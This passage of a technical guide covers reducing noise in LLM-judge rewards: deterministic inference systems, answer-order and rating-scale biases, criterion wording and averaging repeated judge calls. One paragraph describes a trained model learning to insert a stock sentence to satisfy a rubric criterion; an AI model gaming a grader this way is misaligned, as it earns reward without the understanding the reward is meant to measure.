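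### Cheaper ways to get identical replies

LLM-42 and CoRun both rely on most fast routines adding numbers in the same order when the batch's size and shape stay the same. Moving a request to another position in the batch then doesn't change its result.

LLM-42 first generates tokens with the ordinary fast routines. It periodically runs the most recent tokens through the model again in a fixed-size check that always adds numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and regenerates everything after it. It runs these checks only for requests that require a deterministic reply. In the 11-request test, throughput was 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in the ordinary mode.

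LLM-42 is attractive when few requests need identical replies, but a judge server may need them for every call. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 beat SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads even when every request needed identical replies. Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

The share of tokens that LLM-42 discards may explain part of this disagreement. Gond and colleagues recomputed at most 11% of tokens with their 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhao and colleagues found that the check rejected 18% for Qwen3 8B, 24% for Qwen3 32B and 45% for Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that small differences in the router's scores caused the 45% rate.

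CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps the batch shape constant. It processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy requests at every later step until the batch reaches a fixed size, such as 256 requests. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than vLLM's in batch-invariant mode. The gain disappears when the server is nearly idle, because most of each batch is then padding. CoRun therefore suits a grader that sends hundreds of judge calls at once better than one that sends a few at a time.

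Zhao and colleagues support CoRun's guarantee with a proof, but their practical test used only 32 prompts per model, with replies of at most eight tokens. Such a test would reveal little about a judge that writes long reasoning.

Detent is the newest of these systems. Many fast routines are already batch-invariant, but the serving program chooses between them according to the batch. Detent fixes only the values that determine this choice, then searches for the fastest settings for the expected traffic. The delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of ordinary serving, a much smaller slowdown than in the built-in modes. Settings tuned for the wrong traffic can be slower by a factor of up to 4.17. If these results hold on other systems, speed will no longer be a strong reason to avoid deterministic judging.

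### Checking that a deterministic mode works

Switching on a deterministic mode does not guarantee identical logits. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, with one type of GPU. The tests varied the batch, how the server divided the prompt into chunks, and whether it reused stored computation for the start of the prompt. They also compared the logits from generating a reply normally with those from processing the same text all at once.

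The table shows how many pairs of logits matched bit for bit. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are alternative attention routines.

| Model and mode | Different batch | Different chunks | Stored opening | Reply processed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, vLLM ordinary | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 3 of 14 | 53 of 384 |
| Llama, vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 or Triton | All | All | All | All |
| Llama, SGLang deterministic, FA3 | All | All | All | All |
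| Llama, SGLang deterministic, Triton | All | All | 13 of 14 | 3 of 384 |
| Gemma, vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 11 of 14 | 5 of 384 |
| Gemma, vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 13 of 14 | 192 of 384 |
| Gemma, SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 384 |
| Gemma, SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 9 of 14 | 3 of 384 |

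The first three columns matter most for a judge. The failures in the last column would not normally make two judge calls differ, because both calls generate their replies token by token. Those failures could matter if a server interrupts a reply and later reprocesses its text, and they also matter for trainers that recompute the probabilities of generated tokens.

Xin and colleagues found no failures when they tested both programs' modes on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B-A3B while varying the batch and the stored part of the prompt. The two studies used different models, so their results are compatible. A mode that works for one judge may fail for another, and changing only the attention routine can make it fail.

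Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched on every comparison and comes with a formal proof. It was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Their tests compare complete sets of logits, and most differences in the last bits would not change a token. The failures therefore show that the guarantee is incomplete, but not how many verdicts would flip.

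### What identical arithmetic would do for a judge

No published test seems to compare a judge's verdicts with and without batch-invariant inference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggested batching as a cause of the verdict flips that remained at temperature 0 but did not test this.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives a better estimate of how often hosted judges flip at temperature 0. It fixed the model version and graded the answers of ten models ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2, another set of chatbot prompts. Among items where its verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that about one item in eight was unstable.

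Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between identical calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. Differences in serving arithmetic may explain these flips, but so may other factors that providers don't disclose. The rates are therefore an upper bound on the flips that batch-invariant inference could remove from these judges.

An operator with an open-weight judge can run the missing test with little compute. The judge grades the same saved rollouts ten times with greedy decoding in the ordinary mode, under realistic load, and ten times in the deterministic mode. With the prompt, hardware and software held fixed, flips in the ordinary mode come from batching and stored prompts. If grades still flip in the deterministic mode, that mode does not fully work for that model.

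With batch-invariant inference, sampled replies can also be identical between calls, but only if each request has a fixed seed. SGLang's deterministic mode supports this.

Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies from SGLang changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. The replies stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. An operator who needs repeatable seeded verdicts should therefore avoid mixing sampling settings on one SGLang server.

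Batch invariance does not reduce bias either, and it leaves a greedy judge with the fixed errors described in the previous section.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic inference is harmful because it hides the range of answers a model could give. They show that checking only the greedy answer can miss rare unsafe replies. This is a good reason not to rely on one greedy reply, but it is a weak argument against batch-invariant arithmetic, because a batch-invariant server can still sample many replies with different seeds. The spread between those replies then comes only from the model's own probabilities.

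Some papers report that batch-invariant inference stabilises reinforcement learning by removing a mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model. The two often compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one of Xin and colleagues' runs, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary serving, but reached 0.843 when the probabilities matched exactly. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and found that correcting for the mismatch in the training method also prevented it. This benefit is unrelated to judges, so neither result shows that a deterministic judge trains a better model.

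The clearest benefit of batch-invariant inference for a grader is easier debugging and review, as mentioned in the previous section. A saved prompt returns the same greedy reply at any server load, as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

### What remains possible with a hosted judge

A customer of a hosted judge usually can't choose the routines, control the batch or see the hardware. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each reply that helps customers notice changes to the system. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" replies. A matching fingerprint is evidence that the configuration stayed the same, but it doesn't rule out differences caused by server load.

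Customers can still limit their exposure to near-ties by asking for the verdict before the explanation, so that nothing in the explanation can change the verdict. This does not help with judges that always reason before replying.

Sending the judge the same outputs every day, including borderline ones, makes sudden changes easier to spot. Occasional flips on borderline outputs are normal, but if many verdicts move in the same direction on one day, the provider has probably changed something.

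When the hosted judge is an open-weight model, the customer can check the service more directly. Karvonen and colleagues propose requesting greedy replies and running the same text through a trusted copy of the model to see whether it would have chosen the same tokens. In their experiments, the service and the copy used the same settings and seed, and more than 98% of tokens matched. With about 300 tokens, they could detect almost perfectly when a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

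The check is worthwhile because providers of the same open-weight model can differ a lot. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool use was only 61–72% similar to the reference version's. A customer who switches between such providers may in effect be switching to a different judge.

The check cannot make a hosted judge repeatable. If exact repeatability matters, the surest option is to run an open-weight judge on dedicated hardware, keep the software version fixed, and test the deterministic mode on real grading prompts.

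## Order and wording of the judge's prompt

A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt may still give a different one when the answers, criteria or rating levels are reordered. This sensitivity causes bias if the order is fixed, but shuffling the order between runs turns it into run-to-run variance, which averaging can reduce.

### Two candidate answers

By 2023 researchers knew that judges often favour the answer in a particular position, and some had begun grading each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. Newer judges still have this bias, though to very different degrees. *Reliability without Validity* had 17 judges compare answers in both orders at temperature 0. On average, swapping the answers changed the verdict on 9.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17.3% of JudgeBench pairs. On JudgeBench, the figure was 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.0% for GPT-4o mini.

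Some verdicts that change when the two answers are swapped would have changed without the swap. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs after the swap, but two identical calls to it disagreed on about a tenth of the pairs. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9%, and nearly all of those changes came from the order, because its verdicts rarely differ between identical calls. A test of order effects should therefore include repeated identical calls as a control.

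Changing the order of the answers between runs can add variance to a judge's verdicts. For example, suppose a judge prefers answer A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second.

| How the grader orders the answers | A's average win rate | Variance of one verdict | Variance of the mean of two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| A always second | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
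| Random order on each call | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| One call in each order | 0.7 | – | 0.085 |

With random ordering, the variance of 0.21 has two parts. The variance within orders is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17. The variance between orders is 0.04, because each order's win rate is 0.2 away from the overall rate of 0.7. Balanced ordering, which makes one call in each order, removes the between-order variance because every pair of calls contains both orders. The mean of the two calls then has a variance of 0.17/2 = 0.085, compared with 0.21/2 = 0.105 for two random orders.

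Always showing A first gives the lowest variance in the table, but A's win rate is then 0.2 too high.

Balanced ordering helps most when a judge is repeatable but sensitive to order. If a greedy judge always picks the first answer, random ordering gives the maximum variance of 0.25, while balanced ordering gives each answer a score of 0.5 every time. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses balanced ordering to compare a reference answer with a candidate, scoring both against a rubric several times in each order and averaging the differences. Training can also make a judge less sensitive to answer order, and *J4R* (2025) does this with a variant of GRPO.

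In training, the best ordering depends on what the grader compares. If it compares every rollout with the same reference answer, it can put the rollout in the same position each time. All the rollouts then get a similar boost or penalty, and much of it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Some remains because position matters more in close comparisons than in clear ones. Random ordering would instead turn the shared shift into noise that differs between rollouts. If the grader compares rollouts with each other, one of them has to come first, so balanced ordering is safer.

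### Several rollouts in one prompt

A grader can save calls by scoring a group of rollouts listed in one prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured position bias in such lists by correlating the distance between two responses in the list with the judge's preference between them. Asking directly for the finished list produced the most position bias, and a method with intermediate reasoning produced the least. But reasoning does not reliably reduce position bias. When the same study compared answers in pairs, judges that gave no reasoning had fewer extreme differences in judgment between the two orders.

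Those correlations don't show how much position changes the reward. If a judge's score dropped by 0.02 with each place in a list of eight, for example, the first rollout would get 0.14 more than an equally good one in last place. The standard deviation due to position would be about 0.046. In a group whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, position would add about a fifth as much variance as the differences in quality.

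If the list follows the order in which the model generated the rollouts, position is unrelated to quality, so its effect on the scores acts as noise in training. Sending the same list again would not reveal this noise, because every rollout would keep its position.

A second call with the list reversed exactly cancels a steady drift like this one. Cancelling any pattern across positions takes eight calls, with each rollout appearing in each position once. Grading the rollouts separately would also take eight calls, but with much shorter prompts.

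### The levels and labels of a rating scale

When a prompt lists the levels of a rating scale, the judge in effect answers a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight judges rate stories, summaries and chatbot answers from 1 to 5. They used ten orders of the five levels, so that each level appeared in each position twice. Without position bias, a judge would choose each position about 20% of the time. On SummEval's news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. gpt-oss-20b chose the first position more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while gpt-oss-120b was close to even.

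The bias also appeared with only two levels, and for most judges it was weakest with three or five levels. A prompt that lists "met" and "not met" for a criterion could therefore have the same bias.

Xu and colleagues then compared balanced orders, random orders, and one fixed order, using ten calls for each. Scores from balanced and random orders agreed with human ratings about equally well, with no clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons, which makes sense because ten random orders already average out most of the effect. Balanced orders did better than the fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons. For gpt-oss-20b on SummEval, they raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.083.

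Some of that gain may come from finer-grained scores rather than from removing bias. At temperature 0, ten calls in one order return nearly the same whole number each time, so averaging them adds little detail. Averaging over ten different orders gives finer gradations. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten.

Xu and colleagues found that changing the order of the levels also changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Whole-number scores often tie, though, so some of these changes may depend on how the ranking breaks ties.

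A repeatability test can miss noise caused by shuffling the options in the judge's prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric shuffles the options of multiple-choice criteria by default, but it uses a fixed seed for each item, so a rerun repeats the same order. If each rollout counts as a separate item, rollouts in one group can get different orders, and regrading them will not reveal the resulting noise unless the operator changes the master seed. When Rao and Callison-Burch switched shuffling off, accuracy changed by −0.4, −4.3 and +4.6 percentage points for three judges. They ran each configuration once, so these differences may be due to chance.

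The numbers attached to the levels also affect the scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, left the descriptions unchanged, and converted the scores back. They also repeated the original prompt as a control. They ran all seven judges at temperature 0. The table shows the results for three of them on SummEval.

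| Judge | Same score on an exact repeat | Same score after reversing the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |

Almost all of Gemma's disagreements come from reversing the scale, while most of GPT-5.4's also occur on an exact repeat, even though the two judges look equally sensitive in the last column. Across five test sets, agreement was lower after reversal than on a repeat in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and test set. These figures count changed scores regardless of direction, so they may include uniform shifts, which GRPO cancels.

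Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the two directions, which doubles the number of calls. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends changes that add no calls, such as listing the levels from highest to lowest or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals. Because judges are biased in different directions, an operator should test these layouts on human-labelled outputs before choosing one.

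### One call for the whole rubric or one call per criterion

If one prompt contains the whole rubric, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues had their judges score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and rotated the order. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests, which covered six judges and ten criteria. Even a small shift can be significant when a test covers hundreds of texts, so the effect is common but not necessarily large.

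One likely cause is that the judge writes its verdicts in sequence, and each depends on the text before it. After failing an answer on accuracy, the judge may be more likely to fail it on clarity. Rao and Callison-Burch give this halo effect as a reason to use a separate call for each criterion, so that one verdict can't influence another. An answer's confident tone could still make the judge too lenient on every criterion, but it would do so on every repeat, which makes it a bias rather than a source of run-to-run variance.

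Halo effects also increase run-to-run variance, through the covariance terms introduced with the five-criterion example. When k equally weighted criteria are equally uncertain and every pair of verdicts has correlation ρ across repeated calls, the variance of the reward is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent verdicts. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, four of which pass with probability 0.7 while the other six never vary, the reward's standard deviation is 0.09 with independent verdicts and 0.13 when ρ is 0.3.

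Operators can use saved repeated calls to measure whether verdicts on different criteria vary together. For each output, they compare the variance of the total reward with the variance that the formula for independent criteria predicts. If the actual variance is consistently higher across many outputs, the verdicts are positively correlated.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more because the judge reads the answer again each time. Suppose the instructions, question and answer take 1,500 tokens, each of ten criteria adds 30, and each verdict with a short explanation takes 60. A single call uses 1,800 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Ten calls use 15,300 input tokens and the same 600 output tokens. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for a stored prompt opening, the input for the ten calls costs as much as 3,150 tokens at full price. To get this discount, the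 grader must put the criterion after the shared text. It may also need to send one call before the others so that the opening is stored when they arrive.

Even with a separate call for each criterion, grading can cost little if the judge model is cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on Gemini 3 Flash for a training run of 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and about seven criteria per rubric. They graded criteria separately throughout, so their experiments don't show how much separate calls improved the reward.

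A compromise is to grade the criteria with the largest weights or the most unstable verdicts in separate calls, and grade the rest together. Since weights are squared in the variance formula, a few separate calls may remove most of the avoidable noise. The criteria graded together should appear in the same order for every rollout in a group, so that a shared shift can cancel.

### Writing criteria that leave less to interpretation

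Take the earlier question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. A vague criterion might be:

> The answer deals appropriately with the risks of treatment.

The judge has to decide which risks matter, how many the answer should mention and whether a general warning is enough. It may decide differently on each call, especially if it reasons before giving its verdict. A better version splits the criterion in two:

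> The answer names at least one specific harm of correcting the whole deficit at once, such as metabolic alkalosis or low potassium. A general warning such as "use caution" does not count.

> The answer recommends repeating the blood tests before giving more bicarbonate.

Each new criterion covers one thing that the judge can find in the text, and the first also specifies how to grade the most likely borderline case. Rao and Callison-Burch take similar principles from educational testing: a criterion should measure one quality, describe observable behaviour, and match what the assessor wants to measure.

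The last principle is the easiest to neglect when making a criterion more precise. A model could learn to add a stock sentence about low potassium to every answer, whether or not it understood the risk. The judge would very consistently mark the criterion as met, so the reward would have low variance but a new bias. If the operator cares about the explanation, another criterion should require the answer to explain why a full correction could cause the harm.

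Choi and colleagues found some evidence that more detailed instructions make judges less sensitive to small changes in wording. They created versions of judge prompts with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. For each version, they calculated the spread of estimated quality among outputs with the same rating, then measured how much that spread varied between versions. A lower value means the judge was more consistent. On TopicalChat, a set of conversations, more detailed instructions lowered this value for Gemini 2.5 Flash on all five qualities, including from 0.17 to 0.04 for groundedness.

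Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. The measure for naturalness fell from 0.10 to 0.01 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.21 to 0.47 for GPT-4o mini. No version was repeated exactly, so ordinary run-to-run variance may account for some of these differences.

The operator can check a rewritten criterion by grading the same outputs repeatedly with both the old and new versions. The new version should reduce disagreement between calls and agree with human labels at least as well as the old one. Some outputs should come from outside the set that was borderline under the old wording, because the new wording may create new borderline cases.

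### Changing the template

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also tested two prompt templates that it describes as semantically equivalent. For ten of the questions, the same two judges compared the answers 20 times with each template. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, two for GPT-4o mini and three for GPT-4.1 mini. The flip rate on a question changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points.

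Some of the five changes could be due to chance, because the test did not repeat the same template as a control. If a judge prefers one answer 60% of the time, two sets of 20 calls with the same template will produce different majorities about 30% of the time. In the paper's main experiment, 11 of the 58 combinations of judge and question had a flip rate above 35%. If the ten questions in the wording test were typical, about four of the 20 combinations would have a flip rate that high, and one or two of their majorities would change by chance.

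The templates were also less equivalent than the paper suggests. The first told the judge to consider quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness, while the second asked which answer better satisfied the request and told the judge to think step by step. The second generally produced more flips, which fits the evidence that judges are less consistent when they reason before the verdict. The result shows that rewriting a template can change verdicts, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from wording alone.

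A template that stays the same throughout training adds no run-to-run variance, but it still affects which outputs earn the most reward. For example, one template might lead the judge to prefer a complete answer to a short one 70% of the time, while another might lead it to prefer the short one 70% of the time. These templates would train the model in opposite directions, but the variance across repeated calls is 0.21 per verdict for both, so choosing between them requires human labels.

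Changing the template during training also changes the training target. Before switching, the operator can regrade saved groups of rollouts, grading each rollout several times with each template, and compare the average rankings within each group. If the rankings differ, the new template rewards different outputs. Some graders combine verdicts from several wordings, which makes the reward depend less on any one template.

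## Averaging repeated calls to one judge

An operator can reduce run-to-run variance by calling the same judge several times on each output and averaging the verdicts. This leaves the judge's average preferences unchanged, and the first few extra calls help most. When rollouts are cheap compared with judge calls, spending the same money on extra rollouts helps more.

### Why the variance falls as 1/k

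If one call returns a reward with variance σ², the sum of k independent calls has variance kσ², because independent variances add. Dividing the sum by k to get the mean divides its variance by k²:

variance of the mean = kσ² / k² = σ² / k

Averaging k calls divides the standard deviation by only the square root of k. In the five-criterion example, it drops from 0.14 with one call to 0.07 with four and 0.03 with sixteen.

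A rubric already does some of this averaging across its criteria. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) expresses the benefit as an effective number of criteria, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which is about 4.5 for weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Repeated calls are therefore less necessary when the rubric is long and evenly weighted.

The 1/k law for the variance of the mean fails when calls are not independent. A verdict cache returns the first reply every time, so the mean equals the first verdict. A fixed seed has the same effect on a server with repeatable arithmetic, so each call needs its own seed. Greedy decoding also gives nearly identical replies, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) notes that such repeats provide little or no information about the judge's variance.

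*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends at least ten trials at temperature 0, but it bases that number on verdicts sampled at temperature 1, so the advice doesn't follow from the data. At temperature 0, judging each answer order once would probably give much of the benefit of ten trials.

Calls made close together can also share an error, which averaging them does not reduce. In the earlier analysis of variance, repeat error had a variance of 0.0084 and the output-by-day effect had a variance of 0.0016. Averaging four calls from the same day lowers the total variance from 0.0100 to 0.0037, rather than to the 0.0025 expected if their errors were independent. More calls that day cannot bring it below 0.0016.

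### Mean or majority vote

A grader can also combine pass-or-fail verdicts by majority vote. The table gives the probability that a vote returns the judge's more likely verdict.

| Pass probability | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 11 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

If a judge passes an output with probability 0.8 on each independent call, a majority vote of three calls passes it with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Voting works well when the judge is fairly consistent but barely helps on borderline outputs. At a pass probability of 0.55, a majority vote needs about 270 calls to return the more likely verdict 95% of the time.

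The mean of repeated grades is usually a better reward than their majority vote, because the vote discards the margin. Suppose the judge passes one output with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and grades each five times. Counting ties as half, the means rank the two outputs correctly 98% of the time and the votes 94%.

Voting also exaggerates a judge's slight lean toward pass or fail, much as greedy decoding does. If two outputs have pass probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a majority vote over eleven calls gives them average rewards of 0.63 and 0.37, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.27. The vote is still very noisy, with a variance of 0.23 compared with 0.02 for the mean of the same eleven calls. Voting makes more sense when the reward needs a definite yes or no, such as a bonus for meeting every criterion.

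### How quickly real votes settle

*The Coin Flip Judge?* drew random samples of different sizes from the 50 verdicts it had for each question and compared each sample's majority with the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched that majority 86.6% of the time. Three verdicts were enough for 90% agreement on average, and 11 for 95%.

If every question had flipped at the average rate of 13.6%, three votes would have reached 95%. It took 11 because a minority of questions produced most of the flips. The 14 "easy" questions, with flip rates below 10%, needed three votes for 95%. The 15 "hard" ones needed 15 votes for 90% and more than 50 for 95%. The paper's abstract mentions 15 votes for hard questions right after the 95% target, so a reader could easily think 15 votes are enough for 95%.

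A fixed number of votes is therefore too many for most outputs and too few for the rest. The exact numbers may not carry over to other graders, because the study shuffled the answer order and some of the votes were needed to average out position effects.

### Reading an expected score from token probabilities

When a judge answers immediately, a grader that can read the token probabilities doesn't need repeated calls to estimate them. It can weight each possible rating by its probability:

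expected score = sum over ratings s of s × p(s)

For pass-or-fail verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens, because some probability goes to tokens that mean neither. It also checks the effect of a commercial API returning only the 20 most probable tokens, a limit that could hide many of the possible ratings on a 100-point scale.

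G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring generated text, is the usual reference for weighting ratings by their probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that this can help because taking the most probable rating gives very different distributions the same score. Suppose a judge rates one answer 4 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and rates a second answer 4 with probability 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, but their expected scores are 4.1 and 4.45.

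*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the two methods on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated answers one at a time without reasoning, using the expected score raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

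Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. The most probable ratings tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the expected score picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Breaking ties is useful in GRPO, where tied rewards give no signal, but more than a quarter of the broken ties favored the worse answer.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scores from the full distribution usually beat single decoded ratings, although the best rating scale varied with the judge and the dataset.

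Expected scores reduce variance much less when the judge reasons first, because averaging over token probabilities removes only the variance that remains once the reasoning is written. In the earlier example with two possible openings, that remaining variance is 14% of the total. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating probabilities was 0.103 of the scale without reasoning and 0.039 after reasoning.

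A grader can reduce the remaining variance by averaging the expected scores from several reasoned replies. If the judge gives its verdict before its explanation, one call is enough. Zhang and colleagues got their best-trained models most often with the verdict first, although they used the verdicts themselves rather than their probabilities.

### Choosing k

Every extra judge call uses money or computing time that could have produced more rollouts. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a rollout costs R to generate and a judge call costs J. Quality varies between rollouts with variance Q, and one judge call adds noise with variance σ². A budget B pays for n = B / (R + kJ) rollouts, each judged k times. The variance of their average reward is

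(Q + σ²/k) / n = (Q + σ²/k) × (R + kJ) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on k. QJk rises with k, and σ²R/k falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best k = √((R / J) × (σ² / Q))

If a rollout costs as much as nine judge calls, and the variance between rollouts equals the variance between repeated calls on one rollout, the best number of calls per rollout (k) is 3. Ten rollouts judged three times each cost the same as twelve judged once, but their mean score has a fifth less variance. For the same budget, any k from 2 to 5 gives a variance within about 5% of the minimum.

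If a rollout costs the same as one judge call, the best k, the number of judge calls per rollout, is 1. Six rollouts judged three times each would cost as much as twelve judged once and have a third more variance.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for benchmarks, where the operator chooses between more test items and more repeats per item. With a fixed number of judge calls, ordinary call noise is the same however the operator divides the calls. More items also average out the differences between items, so repeats help only with a second, quadratic part of the noise.

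The model of k leaves out GRPO's group normalisation and treats differences in quality only as a source of variance, although GRPO learns from them. In large groups the answer probably changes little, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales real differences and noise together. The model is less reliable for small groups.

Both variances should be measured on real training groups, as described earlier. When the two variances are equal, averaging three calls instead of using one raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.75 and the chance of ranking a random pair correctly from 75% to 83%.

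J should be the cost of an *additional* call. Some servers can generate several replies to one request while reading the prompt only once. The cost of reading the prompt then doesn't depend on k, so it should be counted in R instead of J, which raises the best k.

Extra rollouts are a better use of compute than repeated judge calls when the judge needs a lot of compute, as with a large reasoning judge that grades short answers, or when quality varies much more across rollouts than the judge's scores vary across repeated calls. They also help when the model rarely succeeds, because a group without a success can get one only from another rollout.

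Switching to a different judge may be a better use of computing time than calling the same judge once or several times. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the 8-billion-parameter judge had used 25.0 hours of judging time by the checkpoint used for comparison, so calling it three times would have taken about 75 hours. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which scored answers through a small trained probe instead of writing verdicts, used 2.3 hours. The model trained with the smaller judge scored 0.643 on a science test, against 0.594 for the model trained with the larger one.

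### Repeating only the borderline verdicts

Borderline outputs produce most of the noise, so repeated calls are most useful there. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) shows that giving every output the same number of calls is suboptimal when their variances differ. Its method updates an estimate of each output's variance after each call and gives more calls to outputs with higher variance. The method is designed to minimise the largest error on any output, which isn't quite the goal in training, but the same reasoning applies.

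The danger is that the rule for repeating can skew the reward. If the grader gives every failed output a second chance, an output with a pass probability of 0.5 will pass 75% of the time. Even a rule that treats passes and failures alike can cause trouble. Suppose the grader calls the judge twice, stops if the verdicts agree, and otherwise makes two more calls and averages all four. For an output with a pass probability of 0.8, the average reward is

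0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.32 × 0.65 = 0.848

The average is 0.65 when the first two verdicts split, because one of the four verdicts is then a pass, one is a fail, and the other two each pass with probability 0.8. By the same arithmetic, an output with a 0.2 chance of passing gets an average reward of 0.152 overall, so the rule pushes rewards away from 0.5.

The skew disappears if the number of calls doesn't depend on the verdicts that enter the reward. A grader can use a first round of calls to choose k for each output, discard those verdicts, and average fresh ones. It usually takes fewer calls to choose k for each criterion instead, using flip rates from earlier rollouts, and to repeat the same criteria for every rollout in the group.

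In the five-criterion example, the judge is uncertain only about the weight-3 criterion. Four extra calls on that criterion, which bring the total for the rubric to nine, reduce the reward's standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.06. Grading the whole rubric five times would give the same reduction but take 25 calls. When several criteria are uncertain, the number of calls for each should be roughly proportional to w × √(p(1 − p)).

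Skipping uninformative criteria could free some of the calls needed to repeat judgments on criteria whose grades are unstable. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* describes a method that chooses which criteria to judge as training goes on. Models trained this way scored close to those trained with ordinary GRPO and full judging, with about half the judge requests. The experiment did not test using the saved calls for repeats.

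### Training runs with one call and with several

The closest test is in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with judges they had fine-tuned on human preferences. In one method, the judge compared each rollout with a set of reference answers, and the reward was proportional to the number of wins. They tested this method with one verdict per comparison and with a majority vote of eight, for two sizes of judge and models trained with and without written reasoning.

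Eight votes gave the higher score in 19 of 20 comparisons across five benchmarks, by an average of 1.3 points. This is fairly good evidence that repeats help, but the 20 comparisons come from only four pairs of training settings, and the results table gives no spread between runs. The gain may be smaller here than in other setups because adding up wins over several reference answers already averages out some noise. Tests with different numbers of votes showed diminishing returns.

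Changing how the reward was built mattered more than voting. With the smaller judge and a model that reasons, using the probability of the judge's preferred answer as the reward gave 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Counting wins with single verdicts gave 35.8%, and voting raised that to 37.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the probability reward's lower score partly to the judge's reasoning, which pushes the token probabilities towards 0 or 1, but removing the reasoning raised that score only to 32.4%. The probability reward also used a single reference answer, whereas counting wins compared each rollout with several, which may explain much of the improvement.

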